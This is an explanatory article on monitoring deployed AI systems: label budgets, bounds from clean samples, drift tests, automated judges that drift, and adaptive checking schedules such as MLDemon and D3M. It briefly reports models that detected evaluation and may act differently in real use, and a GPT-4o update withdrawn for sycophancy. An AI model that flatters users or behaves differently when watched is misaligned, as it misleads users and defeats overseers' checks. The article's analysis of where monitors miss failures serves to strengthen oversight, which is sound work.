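# Adaptive checking frequency and severity-weighted metrics in the monitoring of deployed AI systems

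## What monitoring a deployed system involves, and why uniform checking misses rare failures

Monitoring a deployed AI system means measuring how it behaves in use so that its operators can notice failures and act on them. The system may be a conventional classifier, such as a model that flags fraudulent payments, or an assistant built on a language model. Engineers have long monitored ordinary software, mostly for crashes, slow responses and outages. An AI system can run without software errors and still give wrong or harmful answers, so its operators also have to check the content of its outputs.

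Judging content properly usually takes a person. A label is a trustworthy verdict, usually from a human expert, on whether and how the system failed in one output. The review budget is the number of labels an operator can obtain in a given period, and the sampling rate is the share of outputs that reviewers label. The operator wants to know the failure rate, which is the share of all outputs, reviewed or not, that are failures of a given kind. An automated judge (a model or classifier that scores outputs for failures) can read every output cheaply, but it makes errors, and the operator needs labels to find out how many.

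### Why tests before release are not enough

Testing an AI system before release does not remove the need to monitor it afterwards. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) write that machine-learning systems are too unpredictable for anyone to test every situation they will meet. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) add that most pre-release tests take place in controlled settings, and that the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. They also point to models that detected they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that those models behave differently in real use.

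Testing also misses rare failures because it covers far fewer conversations than a deployed system handles. If a failure occurs once in 20,000 conversations, a test of 2,000 will miss it about nine times in ten, while a service with 100,000 conversations a day will produce it five times a day on average. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such failures by extrapolating from smaller tests. For each test query, they estimated the probability that it would produce the unwanted behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, which allowed them to forecast risks for up to a thousand times more queries than they had tested. This helps with behaviours a tester has thought to define, but it should help much less when users' requests are unlike the test queries.

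Testers can also simulate deployment by running a model on conversations that resemble real ones. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), direct estimates from such simulations have limited statistical resolution when a behaviour is rare enough. Like any small sample, a small set of simulated conversations provides little information about rare events.

Checks can also miss failures that are not rare. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI explained in *expanding on sycophancy* that the update's offline evaluations had generally looked good. Its A/B tests, which give the new version to a small group of users and compare the results with the old one, had also looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like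 it. The flaw was in the model's general manner, so a larger test of the same kind might well have missed it too.

### What a label costs, and why it comes late

If a reviewer needs six minutes to read and judge a conversation, 500 labels take 50 hours, or a working day for six or seven people. Labelling 100,000 conversations in a day would take 1,250 people. The six minutes are an assumption, but full review would be impractical at any plausible figure, and the reviewers may have to be doctors, lawyers or security specialists. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that qualified experts are hard to hire, and that long tasks by AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) are especially costly to monitor.

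Labels are not always available in time, either, even when there is money to pay for them. A lender can tell whether a model's prediction about an applicant was correct only when the borrower repays or defaults, perhaps years later. In a newer review of 94 sources, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) found 15 that reported this kind of problem, with labels that "arrive late, never, or are removed by corrective action". Corrective action removes a label when, for example, a bank turns down an applicant because the model predicted default, since nobody then learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

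User ratings are a poor substitute for checking. OpenAI concluded that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses and had probably amplified the sycophancy in its update. One practitioner complained to Rao and colleagues that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that those who answer tend to be unhappy.

### Three separate decisions

With labels this scarce, an operator has to decide how often to check, which outputs to check, and which action each finding should lead to. These are separate decisions, though all three are called "monitoring", and improving one does little for the others.

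Operators decide how often to check by setting a usual sampling rate and the conditions under which reviewers should raise it, such as signs of drift (a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in what counts as a correct output for them). They also decide which outputs to check, since the same 500 labels can go to conversations drawn at random or to ones an automated judge has flagged. Operators should decide early how they will respond to failures, even though the response itself comes last. One piece of dangerous advice might justify switching off a feature the same afternoon, while two dozen unhelpful answers might only go into a monthly report. Some operators record these judgments as severity weights, which are numbers that set how much one kind of failure counts relative to another.

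### What uniform review finds

The same example illustrates all the methods that follow. An assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day, and its operator can review 500 of them, a sampling rate of 0.5%. Each day's conversations contain 5,000 minor failures (unhelpful answers), 500 moderate ones (wrong facts) and 5 severe ones (dangerous advice). The operator does not know these numbers. For simplicity, reviewers recognise every failure they read, and each failure occurs in a different conversation.

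The obvious policy is uniform random review, which gives every conversation the same chance of being selected. On average, reviewers then find 0.5% of the failures of each kind.

| Kind of failure | Per day | Failure rate | Found per day, on average | Average wait for one finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 5,000 | 5% | 25 | about an hour |
| Moderate | 500 | 0.5% | 2.5 | under half a day |
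| Severe | 5 | 0.005% | 0.025 | 40 days |

Uniform checking works well for minor failures. One day's sample gives a rate of 5%, plus or minus about two percentage points, and a week's sample narrows the margin to about 0.7 points. The estimate is also unbiased, because the sample doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where the failures lie. An operator who cared only about unhelpful answers would have little reason to use a more sophisticated method.

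The same policy is close to useless for severe failures. It finds one every 40 days on average, but there is a 37% chance that 40 days pass with no finding. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the operator must wait about 120 days, during which the assistant will have given dangerous advice about 600 times.

If severe failures became more frequent, reviewers would find one sooner, but on average just as many would have occurred by then. At a sampling rate of 0.5%, an average of 200 severe failures occur for each one the reviewers find, which takes 40 days at 5 failures a day and four days at 50 a day. The first finding is also hard to interpret. The reviewers have a 16% chance of finding at least one severe failure in a given week at 5 a day, and an 83% chance at 50 a day. An operator who finds one this week could therefore be seeing chance at the usual rate or a tenfold increase.

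Doubling the budget to 1,000 reviews a day cuts the average wait to find a severe failure from 40 days to 20. To find one a day on average by uniform review, the operator would need to label 20,000 conversations a day, 40 times the original budget.

A plain count of failures also hides changes in the severe ones. The assistant produces 5,505 failures a day, of which five are severe. If the severe failures doubled, the total would rise only to 5,510, a change too small to notice on a chart of the overall failure rate.

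### What a clean sample proves

The operator will therefore report "no severe failures found" on about 97.5% of days. How much should that report reassure anyone?

Suppose the true failure rate is p. A random sample of n outputs then contains no failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean sample becomes. The usual convention is to reject any value of p under which a clean sample would turn up less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate still compatible with the sample solves

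(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

If a sample of n contains no failures, the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. For n above about 30, this bound is approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

For 500 reviews the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%, which is 600 of the day's 100,000 conversations. A day without a severe finding therefore shows only that there were probably fewer than 600 severe failures, when the true number was 5. The 600 is an upper limit, not an estimate. If severe failures rose to 50 a day, reviewers would still find none on 78% of days.

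Drug safety specialists have long used this rule, because a trial with a few thousand patients may show no case of a side effect that later appears among millions. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for these specialists, notes that a drug may still cause a reaction that was absent from its trial. The rule also applies to subgroups, where the bound is looser. If a tenth of the assistant's conversations concern health, about 50 of the 500 reviews will cover them, and a clean result puts the rate of dangerous answers in health conversations below 6%. Six per cent of 10,000 health conversations is again 600, so the operator cannot rule out that hundreds of people a day are getting dangerous answers to questions about their health.

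*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long, before accepting a report of zero events. If reviewers recognise only half of the severe failures they read, 500 reviews provide only as much evidence as 250 reviews that catch every one, and the bound doubles to 1.2%, or 1,200 severe failures a day.

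The operator can tighten the bound by pooling days. Forty clean days give 20,000 reviews and a bound of 15 severe failures a day. Lowering the bound to 5 a day takes 60,000 clean reviews, the entire review budget for 120 days. But if the true figure is 5 a day, a sample that large will contain three severe failures on average, so the operator will rarely get the clean run it needs. A more serious problem is that pooling assumes the failure rate stayed constant for four months. Operators monitor systems because the rate may change, and pooling would hide a jump in the last week by averaging it with the 16 weeks before it.

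### How operators monitor in practice

The fullest official account of current practice in the United States is the NIST report AI 800-4, issued in March 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit within NIST, held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 invited experts from outside government, and a larger one with 157 attendees. These add up to 216, though the report gives a total of over 250. Meanwhile, staff expanded a collection of papers from 23 to 87, with a cut-off in June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the statements by theme, using notes and shared documents because nobody recorded the sessions. The report is therefore a good record of what practitioners found difficult in 2025, but it contains no experiment and cannot show how common each difficulty is.

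Rao and colleagues raise questions about how often to check but don't answer them. Attendees asked what the right cadence is and whether the calendar or events should determine it. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The report also includes questions from the literature about what should trigger a new evaluation and when an operator may stop evaluating.

The evidence that cost is an obstacle is firmer, but it includes no prices. Several attendees named the expense of thorough monitoring as an obstacle and said that human review adds to that expense. Attendees also suggested that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of the cost, so either monitoring has to become cheaper or companies have to accept spending more. Attendees also lacked rules for when and how to act. They wanted agreed thresholds for how far a metric may depart from its baseline before someone steps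 in, and one said it was unclear what happens after a monitor detects an anomaly.

Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review covers 37 academic sources and 57 from the gray literature, mostly tool websites and preprints. They distinguish scheduled monitoring, which runs at intervals over accumulated data, from real-time monitoring, which runs continuously as the system produces outputs. Scheduled monitoring is more prominent for traditional machine learning. Real-time monitoring is more prominent for generative AI, where operators want to follow conversations as they happen and block unacceptable outputs immediately. Hybrid systems, which combine the two, occur across all model families. The reviewers decline to rank the three approaches by maturity because the right choice depends on how soon evidence arrives, how severe the failures are, what monitoring costs and how much judgment it requires.

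The part of a monitoring system that runs in real time is almost always software. Naveed and colleagues found that detection and alerts are largely automatic, while people still do much of the work of setting up monitors and investigating the results. In the running example, a real-time monitor would be an automated judge that reads all 100,000 conversations as they arrive. The 500 labels would still arrive only as fast as people could read, so an operator who uses both has a hybrid system, even if the vendor calls it real-time.

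Naveed and colleagues list how much traffic to sample as an open problem. Nineteen of their sources reported difficulty with trade-offs of this kind, such as coverage against cost, and nine offered something to help. Eight sources reported cost itself as a problem, and 14 addressed some part of it, in some cases with adaptive sampling rates. But only nine of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool evaluated it in live production. Another 24 tested theirs offline or under controlled conditions, and 45 gave no formal evaluation. The evidence is weakest for generative AI, where 33 of the 50 sources are tool websites, so the prominence of real-time monitoring there may partly reflect what vendors have chosen to sell.

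## What drift signals show about harm

An operator who can label only 0.5% of conversations can still take easier measurements of all of them, such as their length, their topic or an automated judge's score. A drift signal is a measurement of this kind that suggests drift without using labels. Operators watch these signals hoping to learn of a rise in the failure rate sooner than they could from their few labels, which may or may not work depending on the kind of drift.

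### Kinds of drift

Input drift is a change in the inputs a system receives, while the correct output for any given input stays the same. If schools start using the assistant from the running example, it will receive more homework questions. Its failure rate may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how well it handles homework.

Concept drift occurs when the correct output for an input changes. Suppose a regulator withdraws a drug. People still ask about it in the same words, but the answer that was correct last week is now dangerous. Because the inputs look the same, measuring them more carefully won't detect the drift.

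Either kind can affect a single subgroup. Suppose the rate of unhelpful answers doubles from 5% to 10% in health conversations, which make up a tenth of the traffic, and stays at 5% elsewhere. The overall rate rises only to 5.5%, well inside the two-point margin of a day's 500 reviews. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a decline in only one quality of the answers on one topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even with an expensive judge scoring 30% of the answers. A monitor that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same number of scores. But splitting the data leaves only about 50 health reviews a day, which widens the margin to six points, so the operator would need roughly a week to see the doubling.

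### Similar shifts, opposite outcomes

Cao (2026, *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*) trained a classifier to predict income from Californian records in a US census survey, then applied it elsewhere. Cao measured how far each place's average inputs lay from California's, after rescaling them so that ordinary variation counted equally in every direction. By this measure, Washington, DC and South Dakota had shifted by similar amounts, but the classifier's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota.

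| Place | Input shift | Actual error | Error predicted without local labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (held-out records) | 0.02 | 17.1% | 16.9% |
| Washington, DC | 0.76 | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Montana | 0.75 | 25.4% | 18.7% |
| West Virginia | 0.73 | 28.0% | 17.8% |
| South Dakota | 0.68 | 27.8% | 18.6% |
| Oklahoma | 0.49 | 23.0% | 17.5% |

DC had the largest shift of the five places and was the only one where the error fell. The comparison shows that the size of a shift can be a misleading guide to the change in error, but it can't show how often this happens because Cao chose the places partly by their error rates.

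Errors can also rise when the inputs do not change, so input drift is neither necessary nor sufficient for a higher failure rate. Cao simulated this by drawing inputs from California as before and switching whether a random 15% of predictions counted as right or wrong, which raised the error rate to 27%. One monitor requested labels only when recent inputs looked unusual. With a normal labelling rate of 0.5%, in 316 of 500 runs it raised no alarm within 200,000 cases. Another monitor, which scheduled its labels based on the results of earlier ones, raised the alarm in every run.

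### Tests that compare old and new inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one measurement at a time, such as conversation length, between two samples. The operator takes a reference sample from a period when the system worked well, and a recent sample. For each length, they compute the share of conversations in each sample that are that long or shorter. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time, the test signals drift.

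For two samples of n conversations each, the gap has to exceed about 1.36 × √(2/n). That is 8.6 percentage points for samples of 500, but only 0.6 points for samples of 100,000, which is one day's traffic in the running example. A school holiday could easily shift the distribution of conversation lengths by 0.6 points. An operator who runs the test on all traffic will detect many real changes, most of which may not matter.

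Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many numbers at once. It therefore suits embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents texts so that similar texts lie close together. The operator chooses a function k that measures how similar two embeddings are, and computes

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If nothing has changed, an old text and a new one are on average as similar as two old ones, and the value is close to zero. To set a threshold for drift, the operator mixes the old and new texts, splits them at random into two groups many times, and recomputes the value for each split. The test signals drift if the original value is larger than, for example, 95% of the values from the random splits.

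Neither test uses correct answers, so neither can distinguish a harmless shift like DC's from a harmful one like South Dakota's, or detect pure concept drift. MMD is also less sensitive to changes confined to a subgroup. If health conversations are a tenth of the traffic and only they change, MMD² is a hundredth of what the operator would get by testing those conversations alone.

### Confidence and disagreement

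Signals from the model's outputs come a little closer to measuring errors. A classifier usually gives a probability for each possible answer, and the highest one is its confidence. The operator can compare old and new confidence values with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or track their average. If the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, average confidence equals accuracy, so a drop in average confidence means that accuracy has dropped by the same amount.

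However, drift can break the calibration. The last column of the table above comes from a second model, which Cao trained on Californian labels to predict the classifier's errors from its inputs and its confidence. In South Dakota, this model predicted an error rate 9.2 points too low. Cao set the highest acceptable error rate at 20.1%. The classifier exceeded that limit in four places, and in all four the second model predicted an error rate below it. An operator relying on the predictions would have left the classifier running in all of them.

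Disagreement among models is another signal. The operator trains several classifiers on the same data and counts how often they give different answers to new inputs. When two classifiers disagree, at least one must be wrong, so a rise in disagreement is some evidence of a rise in errors. Agreement is weaker evidence that errors haven't risen, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistakes, and after concept drift they may all give the same outdated answer.

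### D3M

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor based on this idea, called Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M). It is meant to raise an alarm when a shift makes the model worse and stay silent when it does not. D3M works in three stages.

1. The developer trains a classifier whose last layer produces a probability distribution over scores for each answer, where an ordinary classifier produces a single set of scores. The average prediction is the model's official answer. Random draws from the distribution act as alternative models that also fit the training data.
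2. The developer takes a batch of m inputs from held-out data that resemble the training data, and draws 5,000 sets of alternative answers. For each set, they compute the share of inputs on which it differs from the official answers, and they record the largest share. They repeat this for 1,000 batches, which shows how large the maximum disagreement gets under normal conditions.
3. After deployment, the operator computes the same maximum for a batch of m new inputs. If it lies in the top 10% of the values from the second stage (or another share α), D3M raises an alarm.

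This requires no labels after deployment and no access to the training data, which may matter to a hospital that cannot keep old patient records on the device running the monitor.

The guarantee covers an idealised version of the method for yes-or-no classification. This version searches all models of a given type that perform well on the training data and finds the one that disagrees most with the deployed model. If no such model disagrees more on the new inputs than on the old, the chance of an alarm is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If the maximum disagreement has risen, an alarm becomes nearly certain once the batch is large enough, and bigger rises need smaller batches. The method can fail when the deployed model is poorly trained, because the alternatives may already disagree with it so much on familiar inputs that new inputs cannot push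 the maximum higher. The detection rate then stays on the order of α, however many inputs the operator collects.

These signals measure disagreement between models, but the operator cares about errors. If errors rise while the correct answers stay the same, disagreement with some good model must rise too, because the true rule is itself such a model (provided it belongs to the type searched). An alarm would prove harm if rising disagreement also implied rising errors, but the published argument for this has a gap. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the shift changes the probability of any event by at most κ, and they require the disagreement between two models to have grown by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error rate. But disagreement between two models is itself an event, so its probability can grow by at most κ, and no real shift meets the requirement. An alarm does show that models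 which fit the training data equally well now give conflicting answers, so the training data no longer determine which answers are right.

The method does well on benchmarks, though not uniformly. Nguyen and colleagues used three datasets on which classifiers are known to perform worse: heart patients from new hospitals, newly collected photographs, and tissue slides from another hospital. These are the shares of trials in which several methods raised an alarm after 50 inputs, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%.

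| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron (disagreement, with retraining) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on an ensemble's uncertainty | 64% | 68% | 82% |
| MMD with a learned similarity function | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier trained to tell old inputs from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |

The two methods that compare inputs did no better than chance on the photographs, which closely resemble the old ones but cause more errors. The methods based on disagreement or uncertainty did better. D3M detected at least 99% of the declines on all three datasets with 200 inputs, and 38%, 40% and 89% with ten.

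These rates probably overstate how well D3M would work in practice. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly to detect the known declines at a high rate, which an operator cannot do for a decline that has not happened yet. They also repeated the training until they had ten runs with a false-alarm rate below 10%, and excluded the others. Even among those ten, results on the heart data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 points around the 69%.

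The hospital data provide a more realistic test, with over 200,000 patients from seven hospitals and a model that predicts death within 14 days. Nguyen and colleagues first trained the model on older records and applied it to successive half-years up to 2021. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other methods. They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with a growing share of patients over 85, whose death rate was 7.8% against 0.8% in the younger group. Performance fell as that share grew, and D3M and all the other methods detected the decline. D3M's advantage on the hospital data was therefore that it raised fewer alarms when the change was harmless. This matters a lot to staff who would otherwise investigate false alarms, but the evidence comes from one dataset and one kind of harmless change.

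### Refusals and complaints

D3M relies on a fixed list of possible answers. An assistant's replies don't come from such a list, and two replies can differ in every word and both be right, so operators of language-model systems tend to monitor other signals.

One drift signal is the refusal rate, the share of conversations in which the assistant declines to help. Software can count refusals easily, but the rate could rise because more people are making dangerous requests or because an update made the assistant too cautious. The rate can also barely change when severe failures increase. Suppose the assistant refuses 2,000 requests a day, and dangerous answers rise from 5 to 50 because it now answers 45 requests it used to refuse. Refusals fall to 1,955, a drop no larger than ordinary daily variation.

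The rate of user complaints is no more reliable than user ratings, and people who receive plausible but dangerous advice may not realise they have anything to complain about. But each complaint points to a particular conversation, so a reviewer needs to label only that conversation to find out whether the assistant really failed.

### When the judge drifts

An automated judge's average score can fall for reasons unrelated to the system being monitored, even though it looks like a more direct measure of failure than any of these signals. The judge is usually a language model itself, often one that another company can update without notice.

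Li measured how two changes to a judge affected its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average scores of the same assistant answers on four of five criteria, by up to 0.07. Keeping the model but giving it a stricter scoring prompt lowered the averages by up to 0.15, and by up to 0.23 for a set of summaries. The rise is arguably more dangerous because it can hide a real decline. The new judge scored helpfulness 0.064 higher, so a real decline of that size would have left the average unchanged and given nobody a reason to investigate.

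Li's remedy is an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already rated. The current judge rescores these answers at regular intervals, mixed in with new ones. The anchor answers and their human ratings never change, so the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings can change only if the judge does. If that gap changes before or soon after the system's scores appear to fall, the monitor attributes the fall to the judge.

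With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new answers, the monitor detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. After the stricter prompt, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on assistant answers and in every run on summaries. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the new model in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. When Li simulated a larger drop in the judge's scores, the monitor with the smaller set wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs. In the running example, 200 anchors would use two-fifths of one day's review budget, which seems worthwhile to avoid that mistake.

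Fixed anchors cannot reveal every problem with a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" more broadly to include cases where the judge stays the same but users' behaviour or the operator's policies change. A judge may score old answers exactly as before yet be badly wrong about a topic that did not exist when people rated the anchors. The operator needs fresh labels to detect such errors.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM judge that checks short texts explaining why Netflix recommends a title. The system produced hundreds of thousands of these texts a week. Each week, at least three people rated each of about 300 texts, a sample that favoured newer titles, and the majority verdict served as the label. The team compared both the judge and each rater with that label. The judge would trigger an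 alert if its agreement with the label fell more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. This limit is looser when the raters disagree with each other, which is fair to the judge on hard cases but also makes the check less likely to catch a bad judge when the raters are confused.

No alert occurred during a five-week test, so there is little evidence about how well the rule detects drift. The reading was more informative, because reviewers repeatedly found problems that the agreement figures would not have shown, such as comparisons between stand-up specials from very different cultural contexts and explanations that met every criterion but were confusing. The judge and the raters were applying the same incomplete guidelines, so they could agree perfectly and both miss these problems.

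Kong and colleagues also suggest that a sustained fall in the share of texts that pass on the first attempt points to a worse generator rather than judge drift. Li's results make that hard to accept without checking the judge, because a stricter judge would also lower the pass rate.

### What a signal can justify

A drift signal can justify collecting more labels, but it is not enough to conclude that the system has become worse. In Cao's monitor, unusual inputs trigger more labelling, but only the labels can raise an alarm. Cao also proves that using inputs this way can shorten the wait for an alarm. Two earlier systems work similarly. MLDemon combines input signals with labels requested on demand, and Drift2Act uses evidence of drift to set the size of the label audit.

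When failures are common, a small labelled sample is enough for the closer look. With 500 random labels from each place, the operator of Cao's classifier would have measured an error rate of about 15% in DC and 28% in South Dakota, give or take three or four points, which puts them on opposite sides of the 20.1% limit. The operator still needs to cap the extra labelling. Cao's input-triggered monitor had no cap, and after the harmless shift in DC it triggered label requests for about 99.8% of cases.

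Unchanged drift signals do not justify ending random checks, because concept drift may not affect any of the signals. Even a quick investigation may be inconclusive for the rarest failures, because a random sample of 500 with no severe failures cannot rule out hundreds of them a day.

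## How often to check

Manufacturers have long had to decide how often to inspect their products. On a control chart, staff plot a measurement from each small sample and stop the process when a point falls outside either of two limits. They traditionally took samples at equal intervals. In 1988, Reynolds and colleagues analysed charts with varying intervals, where staff take the next sample sooner than usual if the last point was close to a limit and later if it was near the middle.

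The assistant's operator could do the same. Among 500 random conversations, reviewers find 25 unhelpful answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so a limit three standard deviations above the average is about 40. A count of 34 is within the limit, but chance alone produces a count that high on about one day in 20. Reviewing another 500 conversations the next morning would use another day's review budget and help to show whether the rate had risen.

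A factory shortens the interval between checks in response to measurements of the product itself. The operator of an AI system can also respond to drift signals, which cover every output but do not measure failures. This gives four basic schedules.

| Schedule | When reviewers check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The same number of random outputs every day | The effort stays the same when something seems wrong |
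| Signal-triggered | Only after a drift signal crosses a threshold | Failures can rise without moving the signal |
| Mixed | Some outputs every day, more when a signal fires | Fewer labels are left for the daily check |
| Planned increase | More outputs after a new model version, prompt or tool | It is no help with changes the operator doesn't know about |

### The price of an outdated estimate

Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2022), in *MLDemon*, treat the choice of schedule as a trade-off between paying for labels and being wrong about how well the system works. Their monitor follows a classifier as inputs arrive one at a time. For each input it decides whether to ask an expert for a label, and it keeps an estimate of the classifier's current accuracy. The loss it should minimise is

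L = cQ + R,

where Q is the share of inputs that the expert labels, c is the price of labelling, and R is the average gap between the estimated and the true accuracy. With c = 1, raising the sampling rate from 0.5% to 1% is worthwhile only if it makes the estimate more accurate by over half a percentage point on average. In another version of the problem, the operator only wants to know whether accuracy is above a threshold ρ. R then counts only the times when the estimate is on the wrong side of ρ, weighted by how far the true accuracy lies from it.

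If accuracy could jump at any moment, no schedule could guarantee a small R without labelling nearly everything. Ginart and colleagues therefore assume that accuracy changes by at most Δ from one input to the next. For an assistant with 100,000 conversations a day, Δ = 0.0000001 means that accuracy can change by at most one percentage point a day.

This assumption determines roughly how many labels an operator needs. Let ε be the error the operator will tolerate in the estimate. A batch of n labels has a random error of about 1/√n at most, so the batch needs about 1/ε² labels. Accuracy then drifts, and after about ε/Δ inputs the drift alone could reach ε. The operator therefore needs a new batch every ε/Δ inputs, which is a sampling rate of about Δ/ε³. Halving the tolerated error requires eight times as many labels, because each batch must be four times as large and the operator needs twice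 as many batches.

| Tolerated error | Labels per batch | Time between batches | Labels per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 400 | 5 days | 80 |
| 2.5 points | 1,600 | 2.5 days | 640 |
| 1.25 points | 6,400 | 1.25 days | 5,120 |

These figures leave out the constants and a logarithmic factor in the published result, which greatly increase the number of labels needed for a guarantee. For an error of 5 points, the paper's formulas require batches of about 6,600 labels separated by 150,000 unlabelled conversations, or 4,200 labels a day, which is more than eight times the operator's budget. The formulas cover the worst-case drift that Δ allows, so an operator may need far fewer labels in practice, but using fewer would give up the guarantee.

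The same calculation gives the best compromise between labels and errors. If R is about ε and Q is about Δ/ε³, the loss is ε + cΔ/ε³. It is smallest when ε = (3cΔ)^(1/4). The minimum loss is proportional to Δ^(1/4), so drift has to become 16 times slower for it to halve.

### How MLDemon decides to wait

MLDemon is the mixed schedule that Ginart and colleagues propose. Like a fixed schedule, it requests a batch of labels and then waits for a set number of inputs. After each batch, it records how much the estimated accuracy has changed since the previous batch and how large the drift signal was in between. It fits a straight line to these pairs, and as more pairs accumulate, the line shows whether the signal predicts changes in accuracy.

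At the end of the usual wait, MLDemon calculates the probability that its last estimate is still within ε of the truth. It does this in two ways, first from the age of the labels and the value of Δ, then from the current drift signal and the fitted line. It combines the two results using q, a number for how strongly the operator believed beforehand that the signal would be informative. If the combined probability is at least 1 − ε, MLDemon waits for one more input and repeats the calculation. Otherwise it requests the next batch.

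In MLDemon, a drift signal can only postpone labels. The monitor therefore never labels more often than the fixed schedule it started from, which makes the maximum number of labels predictable. An operator who wants extra checks when a signal fires needs a different kind of mixed schedule.

When the operator only needs to know whether accuracy is above or below ρ, MLDemon can wait longer between checks if the estimate is far from ρ. In the running example, an unhelpful-answer rate of 5% needs checking less often if the limit is 15% than if it is 6%. Ginart and colleagues show that when accuracy drifts up and down at random, the average number of labels needed for this decision grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. Halving the tolerated error then takes four times as many labels, ignoring logarithmic factors.

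### What the schedules can guarantee

The main theorem compares the schedules by their worst-case loss, which is the expected loss under the most damaging drift that Δ allows. For slow drift, both the fixed schedule and MLDemon have a worst-case loss of about Δ^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors, and no schedule has a better rate. MLDemon has no worst-case advantage over the fixed schedule because the drift signal may be useless.

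Signal-triggered checking has no useful guarantee of this kind, because its worst-case loss stays above a fixed amount however small Δ is. In the proof, the inputs slowly become identical, so the drift signal settles at a constant value. If that value is above the threshold, the monitor requests every label from then on. If it is below, the monitor never requests another, and accuracy can fall unnoticed. Real inputs will not become identical, but concept drift, as in the case of the withdrawn drug, can also leave the monitor requesting no labels while accuracy falls.

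The theorem has little bearing on typical conditions, where a good signal may save many labels. If the signal tracks accuracy closely and accuracy is stable, MLDemon can estimate accuracy with between a quarter and a half of the labels that the fixed schedule uses. Ginart and colleagues recommend setting q to 1 − ε, but their proof that MLDemon always returns to labelling requires a smaller q. At 1 − ε or above, in some cases it stops requesting labels for good, which they call dangerous. An operator should therefore choose a value somewhat below 1 − ε.

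### Three data streams

Ginart and colleagues tested the schedules on three classifiers whose data changed over time. One filtered 7,300 emails for spam, one predicted rain from 45,000 Australian weather records, and one recognised 400 people in 40,000 photographs as the share wearing masks rose from 10% to 99%. Each batch had 35 labels. For each data stream, they counted the labels each schedule needed to reach target average errors of six to ten percentage points. These targets lay between the error of a monitor that labels everything and the error of one that labels nothing.

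For the stricter targets, the fixed schedule required labels for 7.1% of the emails (about 520), 7.4% of the weather records (about 3,300) and 1.3% of the photographs (about 520). MLDemon did at least as well as the other schedules on every stream. At best, it needed 40% fewer labels than the fixed schedule and about a third fewer than the signal-triggered one.

The savings depended on how well the drift signal predicted accuracy. On the weather records, it predicted accuracy too poorly for MLDemon to postpone any batches, so MLDemon behaved like the fixed schedule. On the photographs, the signal-triggered monitor missed the gradual early decline and requested labels only near the end, when the share of masks rose sharply. MLDemon's regular batches caught the early decline.

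The results support keeping some regular checks, but the experiments used small streams and coarse targets. An error of six percentage points would hide a doubling of the assistant's unhelpful answers from 5% to 10%, and the rate of factual errors is only 0.5%. The experiments also assume that experts answer immediately and are always right, whereas a real reviewer may take hours to get to a conversation.

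### The wait for the next label

MLDemon tries to keep an estimate accurate at all times. An operator may care more about how soon an alarm follows a harmful change, which is the detection delay. Cao derives a lower bound on it for monitors that decide when to request labels from earlier labels alone, without using the inputs. To first order, meaning that smaller terms are left out, the delay is at least

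log A / h + 1/b.

The delay is in rounds, with one output per round, and log is the natural logarithm. The symbols have the following meanings.

- A sets the limit on false alarms. While the failure rate is acceptable, the probability of an alarm within the first m outputs is at most m/A.
- b is the share of outputs the monitor labels under normal conditions, so 1/b is the average number of outputs per label.
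- h measures how quickly labels reveal the change. If τ is the highest acceptable failure rate and r is the rate after the change, then h = r log(r/τ) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/(1 − τ)).

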